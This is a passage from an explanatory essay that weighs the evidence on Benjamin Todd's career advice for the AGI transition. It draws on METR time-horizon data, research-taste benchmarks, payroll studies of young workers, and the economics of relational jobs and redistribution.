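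This does not contradict his advice to save, though it weakens the case for saving as much as possible. He was explaining why people don't need a career that will be safe for 40 years, and in 2025 he had already predicted substantial welfare payments. Savings would still help if AGI never came, or if someone wanted more than the government provided. They would be less reliable if redistribution failed completely, because a government that could let its people starve might not respect their shares either. They would be most useful during the transition, when wages could fall before new payments began. If those payments took two years to arrive, the person in the example who saved 30% could wait for them, but the person who saved 10% could not, even if their investments had trebled.

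## Objections to the advice and the evidence on them

Few published responses to this advice name Todd. The Effective Altruism Forum's copy of his 80,000 Hours article, *The skills AI will make more valuable (and how to learn them)* (2025), drew two comments, one an automatic summary and the other a thank-you. Zershaaneh Qureshi challenged the advice most directly, in the 80,000 Hours podcast interview of May 2026. She asked why employers wouldn't simply lay people off, whether existing managers would take most of the gains, and whether AI would soon automate the jobs Todd recommends for doing good. Other writers dispute premises the advice depends on, mostly without discussing the advice itself.

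### How long the bottlenecks last

Learning a skill is worthwhile only if the skill stays scarce for long enough. In June 2025 Todd wrote that AI could do software tasks that take about an hour, whereas most software jobs consist of projects that take several days. AI progress on such tasks is measured by a model's time horizon, which is how long a skilled human takes to do tasks that the model completes half the time. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), a report from the AI evaluation group METR, put the time horizon of the best public models at up to 27 hours by November 2026. METR found that horizons were doubling about every 3.6 months, which is roughly a tenfold increase each year.

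If that pace continued, AI would be able to do tasks nearly twice as long by the end of a three-month course. By the end of a two-year degree, the tasks would be about 100 times as long, growing from 27 hours to more than a year of full-time work. The trend supports Todd's preference for short training. It also shows how quickly a limit he described in 2025 went out of date, though he had warned that this could happen.

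Errors in METR's measurements would probably make little difference. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) found that the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation of the analysis. A systematic error in the human completion times could make the horizons 2.3 times too long or too short, but at METR's pace that is only about four months of progress.

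Ramez Naam raises the bigger problem that extrapolations of AI's time horizons, including one Todd posted on X, far exceed what AI achieves in real work. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares such extrapolations with data from work at OpenAI and Google. For tasks that AI completes 80% of the time, the extrapolated horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times as long as Google's. If the horizon in real work stayed 33 times shorter but grew at the pace METR reports, workers would have about 18 months longer than the extrapolations imply. Naam finds that the gap is growing, which would give them even more time.

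One likely reason for the gap is that METR's 27-hour figure comes from tasks with checkable answers, and real work is often messier. METR also tried some tasks that require more judgement. When it asked models to design new tests of AI, its staff considered none of the tests useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Todd had predicted this pattern in 2025, when he said that messy, long-horizon work would be hardest for AI.

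### Whether AI is acquiring research taste

Todd also expected research taste to be among the hardest skills to automate. In *TasteVal*, Jaffe and Sherburn (2026) tested one part of it, the ability to choose experiments for a problem someone else has chosen. They gave eight open-ended AI research problems to 20 models and 24 human experts. Each participant proposed an experiment, a separate AI agent coded and ran it, and the participant used the result to decide what to try next. Each attempt could use up to 40 hours of computing time on one advanced chip.

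The best model, Claude Opus 5.5, used computing time 2.3 times as efficiently as the best expert on each problem (95% confidence interval 1.15 to 4.37). An average run cost $282 for the model and $9,123 for an expert. AI is therefore already a cheaper substitute for someone whose main contribution is choosing experiments on a well-defined problem.

The result is less clear for messier research. When Jaffe and Sherburn hid the scoring method on four of the problems, the efficiency of an earlier model, Opus 5.0, fell from 1.12 times the experts' level to 0.54. With only four problems, that fall could be due to chance. The experts had also worked with the scores available. The researchers classified 540 of the models' solutions and found no invented component in any of them, but the experts invented nothing either, tuning or combining existing methods in 92% of their solutions and modifying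 one in the other 8%.

Judging which research is worth doing is closer to what Todd means by taste. In *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) asked experienced researchers to score proposals for AI safety research, and kept 92 pairs in which the researchers clearly and confidently preferred one proposal. The best model, Claude Fable 5, picked the preferred proposal 60% of the time, compared with an estimated 77% for human researchers and 50% for guessing. Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol scored near chance, though both were among the best models at general agent tasks. With only 92 pairs, each model's score is uncertain by about 10 percentage points either way.

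In a LessWrong comment on *TASTE*, a developer of the benchmark distinguishes taste in easy-to-verify research from taste in hard-to-verify research. That distinction fits both sets of results. So far, Todd's claim has held up for deciding what to study, but not for designing experiments when success is easy to measure.

Human taste is also hard to verify. Researchers' estimated agreement on the proposals was only 53% before Baig and colleagues had them discuss their views. If experts agree so little, employers will struggle to tell which applicants have good taste, and a beginner may find the skill hard to prove even if AI lacks it.

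### When the bottleneck moves

Bottlenecks can also move faster than people can retrain. When AI agents began writing code faster than engineers could check it, the bottleneck moved to code review, which most engineers already knew how to do. If the bottleneck in science moved from generating hypotheses to testing them, scientists could need laboratory skills that take years to learn.

The next bottleneck may not be a human skill. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined how much AI was speeding up research at the company. According to the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz's summary in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026), progress had roughly doubled in speed, probably mostly because of AI, and METR saw no bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most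 informative.

Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, concludes that the doubling rules out the strongest views about bottlenecks that some economists hold, but still thinks a shortage of computing power for experiments could slow research later. Much of the reward for scarcity would then go to chip owners. Todd's advice to hold investments would still help, but his advice to learn the bottleneck skill would not, because there would be no such skill to learn.

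### Whether beginners can follow the advice

Qureshi asked why a company whose staff become more productive wouldn't lay some of them off and keep output the same. Todd replied that companies want to maximise total profit, so they will generally try to sell more first, unless customers want little more of the product. He still thought unemployment of around 10% could be quite likely, partly because AI is changing so fast. Workers can move to jobs where pay is rising only if they have time to switch.

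People looking for their first job face a different problem, because managers usually learn by doing junior work. Todd's suggested alternatives, such as side projects and community work, are harder for a graduate who needs a salary immediately or has no experienced colleague to learn from. Todd thinks some consultancies may keep hiring juniors to train future senior staff. But a company that pays for training may lose the trained worker to a competitor, so companies could train too few people even if they all need experienced staff later.

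American payroll data support this concern. In *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (2025), Erik Brynjolfsson, Bharat Chandar and Ruyu Chen used records from the payroll company ADP to compare employment in occupations more and less exposed to AI. The August 2025 version found that employment of workers aged 22 to 25 in the most exposed occupations declined 13% relative to less exposed occupations, after controlling for shocks that affected whole firms. Employment of more experienced workers in the most exposed occupations stayed stable or grew. Because the 13% is a relative decline, it doesn't mean that 13% of these young workers lost their jobs.

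AI may not explain the whole gap. In 2025 Todd attributed most of the weakness in the job market for software engineers to the end of the post-pandemic hiring boom and higher interest rates. The study's controls account for firms that cut hiring across the board, but not fully for firms that mainly cut junior programmers because they hired too many in 2022.

*Large Language Models, Small Labor Market Effects* (2025), by Anders Humlum and Emilie Vestergaard, found that the average effect of AI chatbots on pay and hours in Denmark was close to zero. The study linked a survey of 25,000 workers in 11 occupations exposed to AI to official records, and its first version ruled out effects larger than 1%. The records ended in 2024, when AI could do only short tasks on its own.

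Todd told Qureshi that current employment trends could suddenly reverse, because a capability that grows eightfold a year has little visible effect until shortly before it can do most of a job. This is a good reason not to take much comfort from the Danish result. It also means that it would take several more years of small effects to show he was wrong about the speed, and people choosing a career now cannot wait that long.

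### Who gains, and what happens if everyone learns the same skill

Qureshi also worried that people who are already managers would take charge of the AI agents and capture most of the gains. Todd agreed that this was likely in the short term. He compared it to investment firms that replaced hundreds of traders on a trading floor with a few people at screens.

He expects two effects that could reduce inequality. AI could let less qualified people do work that used to require years of training, so a nurse with AI might do some of what only a doctor could do before. Pay could also rise in physical and service jobs, which he says employ 50% to 60% of workers, mostly at or below the median wage. In the longer run he still expects inequality to grow, because the owners of robots and chips will receive more of the income.

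When a job becomes easier to enter, newcomers can gain at the expense of people already doing it. Todd's figures for ride-sharing apps imply that drivers as a group earned about 2.4 times as much as before, while each driver earned less. Nurses could also see more jobs and lower pay if AI made nursing much easier to learn.

The same could happen to Todd's top recommendation, using AI to solve real problems. He says anyone can start learning it in their current job, which makes the advice accessible but also lets others learn the skill easily. If employers doubled their spending on people with this skill and the number of those people tripled, their average pay would fall by a third. People who learned it early would benefit until the others caught up. Combining it with knowledge of a field such as cybersecurity or power plant construction, as Todd suggests, offers more lasting protection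 because fewer people can quickly learn both.

Crowding is less of a problem for society than for the individual. If thousands more people train as data-centre electricians, each will earn less than the first few did, but the shortage will ease and more data centres will get built. When graduates compete for a fixed number of junior posts, however, better preparation only changes which graduates get them.

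### Working close to AI or in relational jobs

The economist Alex Imas points to another source of work, which he calls relational jobs. People value these jobs partly because a human does them. As Todd described the argument to Qureshi, people typically buy more of such services as they get richer. Luxury crafts, art and childcare are possible examples. Customers might still want a human even if AI could do the work perfectly well.

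Relational jobs could support high wages even if they made up a small part of the economy. Suppose output per worker grows tenfold, relational jobs are the only paid work left, and as many people work as now. If workers currently receive about 60% of output, customers would need to spend only 6% of the new output on relational services to keep average pay at today's level. If they spent 12%, pay would double. This assumes all the money goes to the workers. Todd also expects many people to stop working because they can live on a basic income or investments, which would leave more for those who continue.

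He thinks, however, that demand may not be high enough. In his 2025 article he wrote that even if people still want human-made art, not everyone can be an artist. Customers might also accept a machine once it is much cheaper, as with recorded music at weddings.

Todd chooses between the two kinds of work mainly by timing. He advises people to work on whatever is limiting AI progress while that work is rising in value, and to consider relational jobs later. Someone who becomes a tailor now would avoid competing with AI but would miss the years when AI-related skills might pay most.

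Moving into relational work later could be harder than Todd implies. Some relational jobs, such as waiting tables, are easy to enter, so many workers leaving other jobs could take them up and hold down pay. Others depend on a craft or a reputation that takes years to build. Anyone planning to rely on these may need to start while still working close to AI, for instance by building an audience in their spare time.

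The economist Benjamin Jones gives career advice very similar to Todd's. In Kellogg Insight's *To Thrive Alongside AI, Find the Bottlenecks* (2026), he advises people to focus on bottleneck tasks that computers can't yet do well. For example, he says a computer can do in a minute a statistical calculation that would take him a lifetime by hand, but economics has not advanced nearly that fast because other parts of the research still take time. Jones is more confident than Todd that people will keep finding such tasks. He argues that nothing in history suggests machines could suddenly replace all labour, but no past machine was as general as AGI would be.

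Jones worries most about mediocre AI, which is just cheap enough to replace workers but does the job little better than they did. A company might replace its call-centre staff with AI and save a little money, but customers would get worse service and prices would hardly fall.

Mediocre AI would also do less to raise pay for the tasks it can't do, an effect Todd's advice relies on. In the example of the $800 report, nearly free drafting raised the consultant's pay from $100 to $200 an hour. If AI drafting costs $360 instead, only $440 remains for the four hours of discussion, or $110 an hour. The consultant's hourly pay rises by 10%, but the work on each report halves, and clients have little reason to order more reports because the price can hardly fall. So a worker needs to know how much cheaper AI makes the rest of the job, as well as which tasks it can't do.

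### Individual advice and collective remedies

Career planning cannot create enough jobs if the economy needs fewer workers, and advice to individuals could make a political problem look like a personal one. Todd states that his 2025 article is about how individuals can position themselves, including to help society, and not about how society should respond.

Jones focuses more on the collective response. He argues that if machines replaced all labour, output would be enormous and the problem would be who has access to it, which governments could address through redistribution. For less extreme disruption, he favours retraining and a labour market that lets people change jobs easily. He acknowledges that changing jobs can be extremely painful for someone in a rural area where the main employer has closed, because it may mean leaving family and home.

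These policies would help the people whom Todd's advice helps least, such as those who can't afford to retrain. But a person can support them and still prepare in case they come late. Todd himself encourages political action. He told Qureshi that he wants governments or companies to be able to pause AI development for a year or two if AI starts rapidly improving itself, and that anyone can help build public support for this.

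Todd's advice on doing good can conflict with his advice on job security. Qureshi pointed out that Todd recommends research and engineering jobs that make AI safer, although AI may automate this kind of work before nursing or the trades. Todd replied that as AI takes over more of the research, the part left to humans becomes more valuable because it limits further progress. He added that someone who wants a secure income cares how long the job will last, whereas someone who wants to help society through the arrival of AGI mostly needs to be useful during the transition.

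The evidence on research taste gives this reply some support. Models still judge safety proposals worse than experienced researchers do, so people who can choose the right projects remain useful even if AI runs the experiments. Researchers who mainly design experiments for well-defined problems are more exposed to automation. Todd also recommends safety work outside technical research, since organisations in the field need managers, recruiters, communicators and people who understand government. He says some people have moved into such roles within months, though many of the jobs are very competitive.

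Todd thinks scenarios in which AGI arrives within a few years are the most neglected, which is a reason to start helping immediately. But he estimates that someone with ten years' experience and an influential government post might help 10 or 100 times as much as a new graduate. He therefore suggests that young people give more weight to somewhat later scenarios and spend longer building skills, even though AGI might arrive before they are ready.
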